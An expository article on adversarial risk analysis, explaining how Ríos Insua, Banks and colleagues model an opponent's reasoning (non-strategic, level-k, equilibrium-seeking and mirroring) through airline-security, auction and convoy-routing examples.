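# How David Ríos Insua and Colleagues Model Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis

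## Why a defender needs a model of the attacker's reasoning

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a way of advising one party who has to choose an action while an intelligent opponent is choosing too. That party is usually a defender, such as a security agency or a company with a network to protect, and the opponent is an attacker. By convention, the defender is "she" and the attacker is "he". ARA comes from Bayesian decision theory, in which a person expresses her uncertainty as probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how much she values each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. A game theorist would normally solve both sides' problems together, but an ARA analyst works for the defender alone and uses only her beliefs, including her beliefs about the attacker.

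David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced the method in their paper *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). Ríos Insua was then a professor of statistics at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid, Banks taught statistics at Duke University, and Ríos was a postdoctoral researcher in computer science in Luxembourg. They had done most of the work in 2006–2007, during a risk programme at the Statistical and Applied Mathematical Sciences Institute in the United States. Banks had also served on a National Academy panel that reviewed risk methods at the US Department of Homeland Security. The talk *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)* grew out of that experience.

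The 2009 paper dealt mainly with auctions. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Ríos and Ríos Insua, 2012) applied the method to terrorism, and the book *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Banks, Ríos and Ríos Insua, 2015) also covered sequential games and added a long case study in railway security. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Banks and Ríos, 2016) concentrated on what kind of reasoner the attacker is and what the defender should do when she is unsure. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) listed applications of ARA to piracy, convoy routing, urban policing and cybersecurity, among others, and *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) summarized the whole line of work. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applies ARA to a convoy again, this time one that chooses its route step by step through a city during an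 insurgency.

### The defender's decision

Ríos and Ríos Insua work through a small example from airline security. The Department of Homeland Security must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over US territory (d₁) or not (d₂). A terrorist group must decide whether to try to hijack an aircraft (a₁) or not (a₂). Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, so they call the problem simultaneous. The outcome s is 1 if a hijacking succeeds and 0 otherwise.

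The defender has a utility u_D(d, s) for each combination of her action and the outcome (in the general model it can also depend on the attack). She rates a day without a successful hijacking at 100 if she has no marshals to pay for and 80 if she has them. She rates a successful hijacking at 10 without marshals and 0 with them. She also has a probability p_D(s | d, a) for each outcome given both sides' actions. She judges that an attempted hijacking succeeds with probability 0.8 without marshals on board and 0.1 with them.

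These two inputs give her expected utility for any pair of actions:

ψ_D(d, a) = Σ_s u_D(d, s) p_D(s | d, a)

For instance, with marshals on board and a hijacking under way, ψ_D is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72. The four pairs have the following values.

| | He tries a hijacking (a₁) | He does not (a₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Marshals (d₁) | 72 | 80 |
| No marshals (d₂) | 28 | 100 |

Neither row is better in both columns, so she cannot choose without some view of what he will do. That view is π_D(a), her probability that he takes action a. Her rule is to choose the d that maximises

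Σ_a ψ_D(d, a) π_D(a)

Given the utilities in the table, marshals are the better choice only if the defender's probability of a hijacking attempt is above 20/64, or about 0.31. Ríos and Ríos Insua forecast a probability of 0.75, which gives an expected utility of 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without. Had the forecast been 0.2, she would have done better without marshals under the same rule and utilities.

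Banks and colleagues call π_D(a) the most difficult input to obtain in practice. To estimate p_D, the defender can use conventional risk analysis, which draws on engineers, test data and accident records. For u_D, she has to examine her own preferences, which is hard, but decision analysts have long experience of helping people do it. π_D(a) is harder because the attacker hides his aims and his choice may depend on what he expects her to do, so the record of his past behaviour can become outdated as soon as she changes her defences. Some analysts have nevertheless estimated attack probabilities much as they would estimate the probability of a storm or a valve failure. Cox, and later Brown and Cox, criticised this practice for that reason.

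Paté-Cornell and Guikema made a better attempt in 2002. They estimated how much each attack was worth to the attacker and made its probability proportional to that worth. Ríos and Ríos Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected utility would always choose the most valuable attack. If one target is worth 60 to him and another 40, he always strikes the first, but the proportional rule predicts that he does so only 60% of the time. In their account, the probabilities in the defender's forecast should reflect her uncertainty about what he values and believes, rather than randomness in his choice.

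### Equilibrium, and what the players must know

Game theory has a way to do without a separately assessed π_D(a). It works out both sides' choices at once. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions (d*, a*) from which neither side gains by moving alone:

ψ_D(d*, a*) ≥ ψ_D(d, a*) for every d, and ψ_A(d*, a*) ≥ ψ_A(d*, a) for every a

where ψ_A is the attacker's expected utility, built from his own u_A and p_A in the same way as hers.

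Suppose the hijackers value a success at 100, a failure at 0 and staying at home at 20, and use the same success probabilities as the defender. A hijacking is then worth 10 to them if there are marshals and 80 if there are not. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If there are marshals, the hijackers stay at home; if they stay at home, the defender saves the money; if she saves the money, they attack; and if they attack, she wants marshals again. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, with marshals flying with probability 6/7 and the hijackers attacking with probability 5/16, the break-even point of about 0.31 found earlier. The defender cannot observe how much the hijackers value staying at home, but lowering that value from 20 to 5 makes attacking their better choice whatever she does, and raises the equilibrium probability of an attack from 0.31 to 1.

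The calculation takes for granted that she knows his utilities and probabilities and that he knows hers. Game theorists usually go further and assume common knowledge: everyone knows these things, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. This is much more than each person knowing the same fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge* gives the case of students who all arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Their knowledge is mutual, but it implies nothing about what any of them thinks the others know. (With only two players, somewhat weaker conditions are enough for a Nash equilibrium. Each must still know the other's payoffs, and what the other expects, and a defender rarely knows either about a terrorist cell.)

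John Harsanyi found a way to relax the assumption in 1967. In Harsanyi's model each player has a type, written τ_D or τ_A, which fixes that player's utilities and probabilities and which the other side cannot see. A strategy is now a function that assigns an action to each type. A Bayes Nash equilibrium is a pair of such functions in which every type of each player is doing the best it can, on average over the types the opponent might be:

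ψ_D(d*(τ_D), a*, τ_D) ≥ ψ_D(d(τ_D), a*, τ_D) for every τ_D and every alternative d

and likewise for the attacker. The averaging needs probabilities over types, and Harsanyi takes these from a single prior distribution π(τ_D, τ_A) which is itself common knowledge.

In a Bayes Nash equilibrium, players can keep their payoffs private but not their beliefs about each other's payoffs. In the airline example, the defender thinks she faces one class of terrorist with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The terrorists would have to know these probabilities, and she would have to know that they knew. Ríos and Ríos Insua find this "counterintuitive and unrealistic", especially in counterterrorism, because computing the solution would require players to disclose their true beliefs about each other, which real opponents try to conceal. Lecouteux later goes further in *Bayesian Game Theorists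 and Non-Bayesian Players*, arguing that the priors in these models are a mathematical artefact and were never beliefs that the players held.

Banks and colleagues also object that people in behavioural economics experiments have repeatedly departed from what game theory prescribes. They add that its solutions tend to be pessimistic and expensive, since they prepare for the most damaging attack when many attackers are less ruthless or less calculating than that. A game can also have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them, so each side may play its part in a different one. They concede that "none of these criticisms is a sockdologer argument" (a sockdologer is a knockout blow), and that ARA can lead to mathematics about as complex as game theory's. For security problems, the point about concealment is probably the most important, because better algorithms may one day find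 equilibria faster, and theorists have already built limits on rationality into their models, but neither helps a defender learn what her enemy is hiding.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Without common knowledge, the defender faces considerable uncertainty, which Banks and colleagues, following Merrick and Parnell, divide into three parts. Their example is a sealed-bid auction in which Daphne, whom they advise, bids against Apollo for a first edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

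Suppose she has not been able to inspect the book, which may be torn or may have notes by John Nash in the margins. Even if she knew both bids, she would not know what she stood to gain. This is aleatory uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the outcome given what both sides do. She also does not know what the book is worth to Apollo, how much money he has, or how likely he thinks a particular bid is to win. This is epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the opponent's aims, beliefs and resources. Finally, she does not know how he chooses his bid, which Banks and colleagues call concept uncertainty. He might compute an equilibrium, or he might just offer some fraction of the most he would pay.

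Aleatory uncertainty goes into p_D(s | d, a), where ordinary risk analysis can handle it, while epistemic and concept uncertainty go into π_D(a). Bayes Nash equilibrium can represent much epistemic uncertainty through types, but it allows no concept uncertainty because it assumes that every type of every player seeks the equilibrium.

### An older dispute

The idea of assigning probabilities to an opponent's moves is older than ARA. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that much of game theory changes if one takes probability to be a person's degree of belief. A player should form beliefs about what the others will do and maximise expected utility given those beliefs, as in any other decision. On this view, distinctions that game theorists had treated as basic, such as that between two players and many or between zero-sum and other games, matter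 little. The difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more, presumably because a player can learn from repetition. They also thought that the search for "solution concepts", general definitions of how a game should come out, had blurred the line between advising players and predicting what they will do. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, also credits them with showing that players can be rational in this sense without their play ending in a Nash equilibrium or any other particular solution.

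Howard Raiffa came to a similar position by studying negotiation. His approach deliberately treats the two sides differently. The analyst advises one side on what it should do and describes, as well as the evidence allows, what the other side is likely to do. Ríos, Ríos Insua and Banks place their method in this tradition in *One-Sided Decision Support for Competitive Bidding*.

Harsanyi disagreed in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), replying that solution concepts exist to spell out what it means to act rationally among people who expect each other to be rational. He argued that rejecting these concepts discards the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect full rationality.

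Kadane and Larkey's proposal also had a practical gap. A defender who accepts it still has to get her probabilities from somewhere, and Wang (2011), in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*, a thesis that Banks supervised, names the lack of any explicit mechanism for this as the main obstacle to using decision analysis against opponents. ARA supplies one. The defender writes down the attacker's problem as she imagines he sees it, which is to choose the a that maximises

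Σ_d ψ_A(d, a) π_A(d)

where π_A(d) is his forecast of her action. She does not know his utilities, his probabilities or his forecast, so she puts a probability distribution over each. A computer then draws one value of everything from those distributions, finds the attack that would be best for him, and repeats the exercise many times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is her π_D(a).

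The 0.75 in the airline example came from 10,000 draws for each class of terrorist. A hijacking was the better choice in 84 per cent of draws for one class and 39 per cent for the other, and weighting these figures by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.75. The attacker's forecast of the defender's choice, π_A(d), is difficult to model because it may depend on what he thinks she forecasts about him. Roger Myerson thought this regress was fatal to the whole approach.

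The procedure partly answers Harsanyi's objection. The simulated attacker is rational, so the analysis still uses that information. It drops the premise that each side expects the other to be rational and that both know this. A defender who believes this premise holds for a particular opponent can restore it by modelling him as someone who seeks an equilibrium. The procedure makes her assumptions explicit and consistent, but they can still be wrong, and the output is only as good as her distributions.

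Ríos and Ríos Insua had assumed that the attacker maximises expected utility, citing research suggesting that terrorists tend to spend their limited resources where heavy damage is likely. The 2016 paper treats this as one possibility among several. An opponent may also behave randomly, seek a Nash equilibrium, or be a level-k thinker, who assumes that the defender reasons one step less deeply than he does. He may use mirroring, which means working through the defender's analysis as well as his own and looking for choices that fit both. Or he may follow prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more than equal gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. A defender who cannot tell which kind of opponent she faces can give each a probability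 and combine the forecasts, a technique called Bayesian model averaging.

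## Non-strategic opponents and level-k reasoning

The easiest opponent to forecast is one whose choice does not depend on any analysis of the defender. Fabrizio Ruggeri, whose course slides *Adversarial Risk Analysis* draw largely on the 2015 book, calls this opponent non-strategic, or level-0. He may act at random, follow a habit, or choose what benefits him most without considering what the defender will do. Non-strategic opponents also include hurricanes and the attackers in Paté-Cornell and Guikema's model, who pick targets in proportion to what each is worth to them.

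A non-strategic opponent can still be sensible. In a small game that Ruggeri uses, the defender chooses Up or Down while the attacker chooses Left or Right. She gets 10 if she chooses Up and he chooses Right, or if she chooses Down and he chooses Left, and nothing otherwise. If she knows nothing about him, the usual rules for deciding under ignorance, such as guarding against the worst case or treating his choices as equally likely, give her no reason to prefer either action. Once she learns that he gets 10 from Right and nothing from Left, whatever she does, she can expect him to choose Right and so choose Up.

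Ordinary risk analysis is often enough for such opponents. Ruggeri describes a captain sailing from Mumbai to Naples, who can risk Somali pirates on the Suez route or pay an extra €500,000 to go round Africa. The chance of an attack is 0.005, its chance of success is 0.4 and the average ransom is €2.3 million, so the expected loss through Suez is only €4,600. The longer route is better under only the most risk-averse of the six utility functions Ruggeri compares. The calculation treats pirates like bad weather, which is reasonable as long as they do not adjust to what captains do.

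### Forecasting from past choices

If the defender has a record of what the attacker did on earlier occasions, she can forecast from counts. She gives each action a_i a positive number α_i, which works like a count of imaginary earlier choices, and adds x_i, the number of times he really took that action. Her forecast is

π_D(a_i) = (α_i + x_i) / Σ_j (α_j + x_j)

This is the Dirichlet-multinomial rule. The Dirichlet distribution expresses her initial uncertainty about his probabilities, and the multinomial distribution describes the counts.

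Suppose in the airline example she has records of ten occasions when a group could have tried a hijacking, and it tried on two. With α = 1 for each action, her probability of an attempt is 3/12, or 0.25, which is below the break-even point of 0.31, so she would not use marshals. With three attempts in ten, the probability would be 0.33 and she would use them. Her choice of α matters when the record is this short. With α = 10 for each action, two attempts in ten would give 12/30, or 0.40, because her initial even split would outweigh the observations.

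Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 as a way to solve games, uses the same arithmetic. Each player repeatedly counts the other's past moves and responds to the counts, and theorists ask whether the process settles into an equilibrium. In ARA, only the defender counts past moves, and she does so to make one decision. She also assumes that each of the attacker's choices came from the same fixed probabilities. An attacker who counted her moves and responded to them would be analysing her, so he would be strategic.

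### An unknown fraction of an unknown value

Without a useful record, she can model the rule he follows. *Auctions*, the third chapter of the 2015 book by Banks, Ríos and Ríos Insua, does this for a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays what he or she bid. Bonnie, whom the analyst advises, is bidding against Clyde for a first edition. If she values the book at x₀ and thinks a bid of x will win with probability F(x), she should choose the x that maximises her expected profit:

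(x₀ − x) F(x)

To find F, Bonnie supposes that Clyde bids a fraction P of his value V. She knows neither number, so she gives V a distribution G₁ (with density g₁) and P a distribution G₂. If the two are independent, the probability that he bids no more than y is

F(y) = G₁(y) + ∫_y^∞ g₁(v) G₂(y/v) dv

The first term covers the cases in which the book is worth no more than y to him, so any fraction of its value is low enough. The integral covers the cases in which it is worth more than y but he bids a small enough fraction.

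In the chapter's example, V is uniform between $0 and $200 and G₂(p) = p⁹, so Bonnie's opponent bids 90% of his value on average and seldom much less. If the book is worth $150 to Bonnie, her best bid is about $75.

The effect of Clyde's reasoning is easier to see if Bonnie knows how much the book is worth to him. Suppose it is worth $175 to her and $170 to him. If he bids a random fraction of $170, and the fraction is below p with probability p⁹, then her bid of x wins with probability (x/170)⁹. She maximises (175 − x)x⁹, which gives 9(175 − x) = x and a bid of $157.50. She wins about half the time, and her expected profit is $8.80.

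These figures assume that Bonnie cares only about average profit. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) also derives level-k bids for risk-averse and risk-seeking bidders. If her utility were the square root of her profit, for example, she would give up some profit for a better chance of winning and bid about $166.

### Adding levels

Clyde may also be thinking about Bonnie. The economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed a way to describe this in the 1990s. A level-1 thinker believes that the opponent is level-0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 thinker believes that the opponent is level-1, and so on. The level describes the person doing the thinking, so a defender who models her attacker as level-1 is reasoning at level 2.

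Each level requires beliefs about different things:

| Attacker's level | What he believes about the defender | What she has to assess | Her own level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that affects his choice | Her forecast of his action | 1 |
| 1 | She is level-0 | His utilities, his probabilities for outcomes, and his forecast of her action | 2 |
| 2 | She is level-1 and thinks he is level-0 | His utilities and probabilities, the utilities and probabilities he thinks she has, and the forecast of his action he thinks she makes | 3 |

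From the second row on, each extra level replaces one forecast with assessments of the three things it depends on: utilities, probabilities and another forecast. Banks and colleagues describe these requirements similarly and conclude that every version takes considerable effort.

Now let Clyde be a level-1 thinker. He still values the book at $170. He believes that its value to Bonnie is uniform between $0 and $200, and that she is the non-strategic one, bidding a random fraction of her value with distribution p⁹. The formula for F, with the roles reversed, gives his probability that a bid of c beats hers:

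F(c) = (9/8)(c/200) − (1/8)(c/200)⁹

The second term is tiny for moderate bids, so he roughly maximises (170 − c)c and bids about $85. Bonnie, reasoning at level 2, should bid just above that, for a profit of nearly $90.

Normally she would not know his value, so *Auctions* has her draw many possible values from her distribution, work out his best bid for each, and use the share of those bids below b as her probability that b wins.

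Bonnie has to estimate more than Clyde's level, because even at a fixed level his bid depends heavily on what he believes about her. If he knew that the book was worth $175 to her but still thought she bid a random fraction of that, he would bid 90% of his own value, or $153. Going up a level can matter less. Suppose Clyde is a level-2 thinker who believes that her value is uniform between $0 and $200, and that she expects him to bid a random fraction of $170. He would then expect her to bid 90% of her value, and his best bid would again be $85.

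(Banks and colleagues print a similar example in their 2020 overview, but its results do not follow from its assumptions. Apollo thinks that Daphne's value is uniform between $100 and $200 and that she bids a fraction of it with distribution p⁹, and they conclude that he should bid 90% of his own value. Under those assumptions, he should bid about $129 if the book is worth $170 to him. Even if he did follow the 90% rule, Daphne's best bid would be about $156, and they give $161.67.)

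### Why one level above

Bonnie can lose profit by overestimating or underestimating how deeply Clyde thinks. Her $85 bid is right only if he is bidding about $85. Against the non-strategic Clyde, it wins with probability (85/170)⁹, about 0.2%, and her expected profit falls from $8.80 to 18 cents. If she bids $157.50 against the level-1 Clyde, she is sure to win but pays over $70 more than she had to.

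A defender's best action depends on what the attacker will do. If he reasons at level k, she has to reproduce his reasoning and respond to it, which makes her a level-(k+1) thinker. If she goes further, she is responding to an analysis that he never made. When there are several opponents, she has to do this for each of them. *Auctions* describes a case in which Bonnie faces one level-2 and one level-1 bidder, and calls her analysis "level-(3,2) thinking".

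She will rarely be sure of his level. The chapter's solution is to give each level a probability p_k, find the distribution F_k of the bid that a level-k Clyde would make, and use the weighted sum

F = Σ_k p_k F_k

Suppose Bonnie thinks Clyde is either non-strategic or a level-1 bidder who bids $85. If she gives level 1 a probability above about 0.11, her best bid is just above $85. At lower probabilities, her best bid is between about $153 and $157.50. The bid just above $85 is worth making even when it will probably lose, because it earns about five times as much as the higher bid if it wins.

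### Myerson's regress

A level-3 Clyde would model a level-2 Bonnie, a level-4 Clyde would model a level-3 Bonnie, and so on without end. In an overview talk on ARA, Banks quotes an objection Roger Myerson based on this regress in 1991. Myerson argued that a player who tries to forecast the others by imagining himself in their position will realise that they cannot decide what to do until they have forecast him. So he needs to know what an intelligent person would expect him to do, which is "the problem that he started with". Myerson concluded that such a player would have to abandon decision analysis and solve everyone's problem at once, as a game theorist does.

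The defender can stop adding levels when she runs out of information, which Banks and colleagues think is more natural than fixing the number of levels in advance. At the last level she uses a non-informative distribution, which spreads her belief evenly over the possibilities. Rios and Rios Insua add that she should then vary this distribution and, if her recommended action changes, gather more intelligence before relying on it.

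Their airline example follows this procedure. The defender believes that Class I terrorists, the more likely of the two types she considers, can analyse her decision, so she describes the utilities and probabilities they would attribute to her. She has no idea what they think she expects of them, so she treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For Class II, she stops one step earlier and judges that they put the chance of marshals at around 75%.

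In this case the stopping point cannot affect her decision. Under her distributions, in about 60% of draws a Class I terrorist would do better by attacking even if he were certain of meeting marshals. Her overall probability of an attack is therefore at least about 0.56 (0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.39), whatever Class I terrorists think she will do, and she wants marshals whenever that probability is above 0.31.

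If Bonnie has no information about how Clyde forecasts her bid, she might assume that he considers every bid from $0 to $200 equally likely. He would then bid $85. If she instead assumes that he considers every bid from $100 to $200 equally likely, which seems just as neutral, he would bid $135. Her own bid changes by $50 depending on which assumption she makes, though neither was meant to add information. By Rios and Rios Insua's test, she should not rely on either answer.

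The defender can also put probabilities on the levels instead of picking a single stopping point. This alone does not end the regress, because each F_k still rests on an assumption about what a non-strategic player does, and she has to give very deep levels little or no weight. The 2021 thesis *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* limits k by the computing power or mental effort available to the decision maker. This is a practical limit on the defender, which her opponent may not share.

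These replies answer Myerson's claim that the approach may be impossible to carry out. The defender needs to forecast one opponent, and if he stops reasoning after one or two steps, she can too. The replies are weaker when the opponent does what Myerson describes and looks for choices that are consistent on both sides. No finite level fits him well, and a defender who expects such an opponent should use an equilibrium or mirroring model. Level-k players also each believe that the other reasons less deeply, so at least one of them is wrong.

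Laura McLay, Casey Rothschild and Seth Guikema combine level-k reasoning with robust optimisation in *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2012). In their approach, a player gives only a range for an unknown quantity, rather than a probability distribution, and guards against the worst value in that range. This suits unknowns that a defender can bound but cannot sensibly give probabilities to, and it avoids having to choose a supposedly neutral distribution. The drawback is that it makes players cautious. If Bonnie knew only that Clyde would bid between $85 and $153, she would bid just above $153 and settle for a guaranteed profit of about $22.

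### How deeply people reason

Banks and colleagues, citing Stahl and Wilson, say that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. Stahl and Wilson's experiments were small, with 400 choices in ten games for their 1994 paper and 576 choices in twelve games for their 1995 paper. Subjects did not play a game repeatedly, so they could not learn from its results. The points they won gave them a chance at a cash prize. Stahl and Wilson estimated that none of the subjects in the first experiment were level-0 and that 17% of those in the second were, with a confidence interval from 6% to 30%.

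Much more evidence comes from Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*. They pooled ten datasets, including both of Stahl and Wilson's, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They fitted five established models of behaviour to nine-tenths of the games, tested the predictions on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. The best predictor overall was Stahl and Wilson's model, in which nobody reasons beyond level 2 and people are less likely to make a mistake the more it reduces their payoff. Its estimates were 32% of players at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2.

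The high share of level-0 players was surprising because many researchers had assumed that such players hardly existed. But the estimate depends on the model. In a simpler level-k model, which does not separate random players from strategic players who make mistakes, it was 18%, with a plausible range of 1% to 42%. Wright and Leyton-Brown also fitted a model in which each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. With this model, they estimated the average number of reasoning steps at between 0.70 and 0.76, about half the 1.5 that an influential earlier paper had recommended.

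The 32–42–26 split doesn't rule out level-3 reasoning, because the model doesn't include that level. When Wright and Leyton-Brown tried versions with more levels, adding level 3 improved the predictions, but levels 4 to 7 added little. So a defender facing human opponents loses little by stopping after a few levels.

She could use these shares as starting values for p_k. Bonnie would give 0.68 to the two strategic Clydes. Both bid about $85 if they think her value is uniform between $0 and $200, so she would bid just above that. But she cannot use the shares to predict what a non-strategic opponent will do, because level-0 players in these models choose at random, whereas the non-strategic Clyde usually bids close to his full value. The laboratory games also had small stakes, with each payoff point worth between one and ten cents, and most gave each player only three actions. An attacker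 who has months to plan may well think further ahead than these players did.

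## Equilibrium seekers and the mirroring opponent

To forecast an opponent who seeks an equilibrium, in which each side's choice is a best response to the other's, the defender can reconstruct the game he thinks he is playing. She guesses his utilities and probabilities, and those he attributes to her. She then solves for the equilibrium and uses his choice in it as her forecast. If she is unsure of the inputs, she solves the game for each set she considers possible and averages the results.

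Suppose the hijackers in the airline example seek a Nash equilibrium. The defender knows how they see the game, except for the value they put on staying at home, which she thinks is equally likely to be 20 or 5. If it is 20, their equilibrium strategy is to attack with probability 5/16, and if it is 5, they always attack. She therefore puts the probability of an attack at the average of the two, about 0.66. Her expected payoff is 74.75 with marshals and 52.75 without, so she uses marshals.

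If she were sure that the value was 20, her forecast would be exactly 5/16, her break-even point, so using marshals would not change her expected utility. A game theorist would still tell her to use them with probability 6/7, but her own calculation would give her no reason to prefer that probability to any other.

### Mirror equilibrium

A mirror equilibrium is a forecast that the defender gets by solving both sides' problems consistently, using only her own beliefs. In the sealed-bid auction in *Auctions*, Bonnie starts with two distributions. One is for C, the value of the book to Clyde. The other is for B, her own value as she thinks Clyde sees it. She then looks for a distribution F_C of his bids and a distribution F_B of hers such that

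- a Clyde with value C bids the x that maximises (C − x) F_B(x), and his bids then have distribution F_C;
- a Bonnie with value B bids the x that maximises (B − x) F_C(x), and her bids then have distribution F_B.

Once Bonnie has F_C, she no longer needs the imaginary Bonnie whose value Clyde is guessing at. She uses her true value b₀ and chooses the bid x that maximises (b₀ − x) F_C(x). Banks calls this stepping outside the equilibrium framework. Wang explains that a mirror equilibrium only predicts what the opponent will do, whereas an equilibrium in game theory is both a prediction of what the players will do and a recommendation to them.

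The equations are the same as for a Bayes Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium requires both distributions of values to be common knowledge. In mirroring, the distributions are Bonnie's opinions, which Clyde may not share. Mirroring also differs from level-k reasoning, which has to start from an assumption about how a non-strategic player behaves. A mirror equilibrium doesn't need that assumption, because each side's behaviour follows from the other's.

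*Auctions* has an example that can be solved exactly. Scaled to dollars, Clyde's value is uniform between $0 and $200, and he thinks Bonnie's is uniform between $0 and $100. With x in hundreds of dollars, the solution is

F_C(x) = 4x/(4 − 3x²) and F_B(x) = 8x/(4 + 3x²), for x from 0 to 2/3

Both reach 1 at x = 2/3, so neither side ever bids more than $66.67.

To check the solution, take a Bonnie with value B. Setting the derivative of (B − x) F_C(x) to zero gives

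B = x + F_C(x)/f_C(x) = 8x/(4 + 3x²)

where f_C is the density of his bids. The right-hand side rises with x, so she bids x or less exactly when her value is 8x/(4 + 3x²) or less. As Clyde thinks her value is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this is also 8x/(4 + 3x²), which is F_B. The same steps for Clyde give C = 8x/(4 − 3x²). His value is uniform between 0 and 2, so the probability is half of that, which is F_C. Each distribution therefore produces the other.

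If the book is worth $90 to Bonnie, she solves 0.9 = 8x/(4 + 3x²) and bids $55.33. She expects to win 72% of the time, for an average profit of $24.90. If Clyde also valued the book at $90, he would bid only $39.68, because he thinks his rival's value is probably low.

A level-k model gives quite a different forecast from the same values. If the book is worth $170 to Clyde, he bids $61.16 in the mirror equilibrium. A level-1 Clyde who assumed that Bonnie bids a random fraction of her value, with the distribution p⁹ used earlier, would bid about $79, because he expects her to bid about 90% of her value. The mirroring Clyde works out that she has good reason to bid less.

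Stepping outside the equilibrium matters most when Clyde is wrong about Bonnie. Suppose the book is worth $175 to her, which he considers impossible. The equilibrium specifies no bid for that value, but she still forecasts that he will never bid more than $66.67. She therefore bids $66.67 and expects to win, for a profit of about $108.

### Two bidders and three

Banks and colleagues acknowledge that when Bonnie's value is within the range Clyde expects, mirroring gives her the same bid as a Bayes Nash analysis. They argue that mirroring still differs from a Bayes Nash analysis because it needs weaker assumptions. Bonnie does not have to suppose that Clyde knows her beliefs, only that he reasons as if he did.

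Bonnie's beliefs can still be wrong. Suppose Clyde actually thinks that both values are uniform between $0 and $200, and that Bonnie thinks so too. He then bids half his value, so Bonnie's bid of $55.33 wins 55% of the time instead of 72%, and her expected profit falls to $19.18. Her best bid against this Clyde is $45, which would raise her expected profit only to $20.25. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from her overestimating her chance of winning, rather than from choosing the wrong bid.

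With a third bidder, mirroring can represent situations that the usual Bayes Nash model of an auction cannot. Suppose the book is worth $175 to Bonnie, and she knows that it is worth $150 to Alvin and $90 to Clyde. If it were common knowledge that all values were drawn uniformly from $0 to $200, each bidder would bid two-thirds of their value. Alvin would bid $100 and Clyde $60, so Bonnie would have to bid just over $100 to win.

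But perhaps Bonnie thinks Alvin has misjudged the market. He believes that everyone's value comes from a uniform distribution between $0 and $100, and that the others believe this too. He therefore expects no rival to bid above $66.67 and bids that amount. Clyde still bids $60, so Bonnie can bid a little over $66.67, win, and save about $33. No common prior over independent values allows this, because Alvin and Clyde disagree about the distribution of Bonnie's value.

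In general, Bonnie uses the beliefs she attributes to Alvin to solve two three-bidder equilibria, one for the bid he expects from her and one for the bid he expects from Clyde. She finds Alvin's best response to the higher of those two bids, repeats the whole process for Clyde, and then chooses her own bid in response to both men. This requires four equilibria and fourteen distributions of values, while a Bayes Nash analysis requires one equilibrium and three distributions. Each equilibrium is hard to compute, because formulas like the ones above are rare and Fibich and Gavish have shown that the standard numerical method is unstable.

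*Uncommon Knowledge in Multiparty Auctions* (Banks and Guo, 2021) proves that the procedure has a unique solution if the distributions of values are differentiable almost everywhere. In the proof, Bonnie treats each opponent as believing that he is in an auction with common knowledge, though opponents may differ in what they take to be common knowledge. So with mirroring, Bonnie no longer assumes common knowledge herself, but she assumes that her opponents assume it.

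### When the attacker moves second

If the attacker sees the defender's action before choosing his own, the ARA and Bayes Nash solutions coincide. He has no need to forecast what she will do, so there is no regress. In Harsanyi's terms, let a*(d, τ) be the best reply to d for an attacker of type τ. The Bayes Nash defender chooses the d that maximises

Σ_τ ψ_D(d, a*(d, τ)) π(τ)

The ARA defender first adds up the probabilities of all the types who would reply to d with a given attack a. This gives her forecast π_D(a | d), and she maximises

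Σ_a ψ_D(d, a) π_D(a | d)

Banks and colleagues show that these are the same sum with its terms grouped differently.

For example, suppose the hijackers see whether there are marshals before they decide, and again value staying at home at 20 or 5 with equal probability. If there are marshals, only hijackers with the lower value attack, so the defender expects 0.5 × 72 + 0.5 × 80 = 76. If there are none, both types attack and she expects 28. Averaging over types gives the same answer as averaging over attacks.

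When the two sides choose simultaneously, the attacker must forecast the defender's action, and the ARA solution can differ from the Nash equilibrium. Banks and colleagues add that ARA solutions tend to be less sensitive to errors than Nash equilibria, because a Nash equilibrium relies on a single estimate of each of the attacker's judgements.

### Routing a convoy

Wang applies mirroring to a simultaneous game in which a defender chooses a convoy's route through a road network while an attacker decides where to place bombs. The defender does not know how much the attacker gains from each hit, or what losses he thinks she would suffer. Her forecast P gives a probability to each possible placement. For each set of payoffs she considers possible, she responds to P and he responds to the route he expects her to take. To be consistent, P must equal the average of his responses. Wang calls a consistent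 forecast a mirroring fixed point and proves that at least one exists when the number of possible payoff sets is finite.

An iterative algorithm looks for it:

1. Start with any forecast P.
2. Draw many sets of payoffs from the defender's distributions. For each one, find the best route for her against P, using the payoffs he attributes to her, and then his best placement against that route.
3. Let R be the average of those placements. In round t, replace P with t/(t+1) × P + 1/(t+1) × R.
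4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until P hardly changes, then choose the convoy's route using P and the defender's true losses.

This resembles fictitious play, except that all the rounds take place in the defender's computer before she makes her one real decision.

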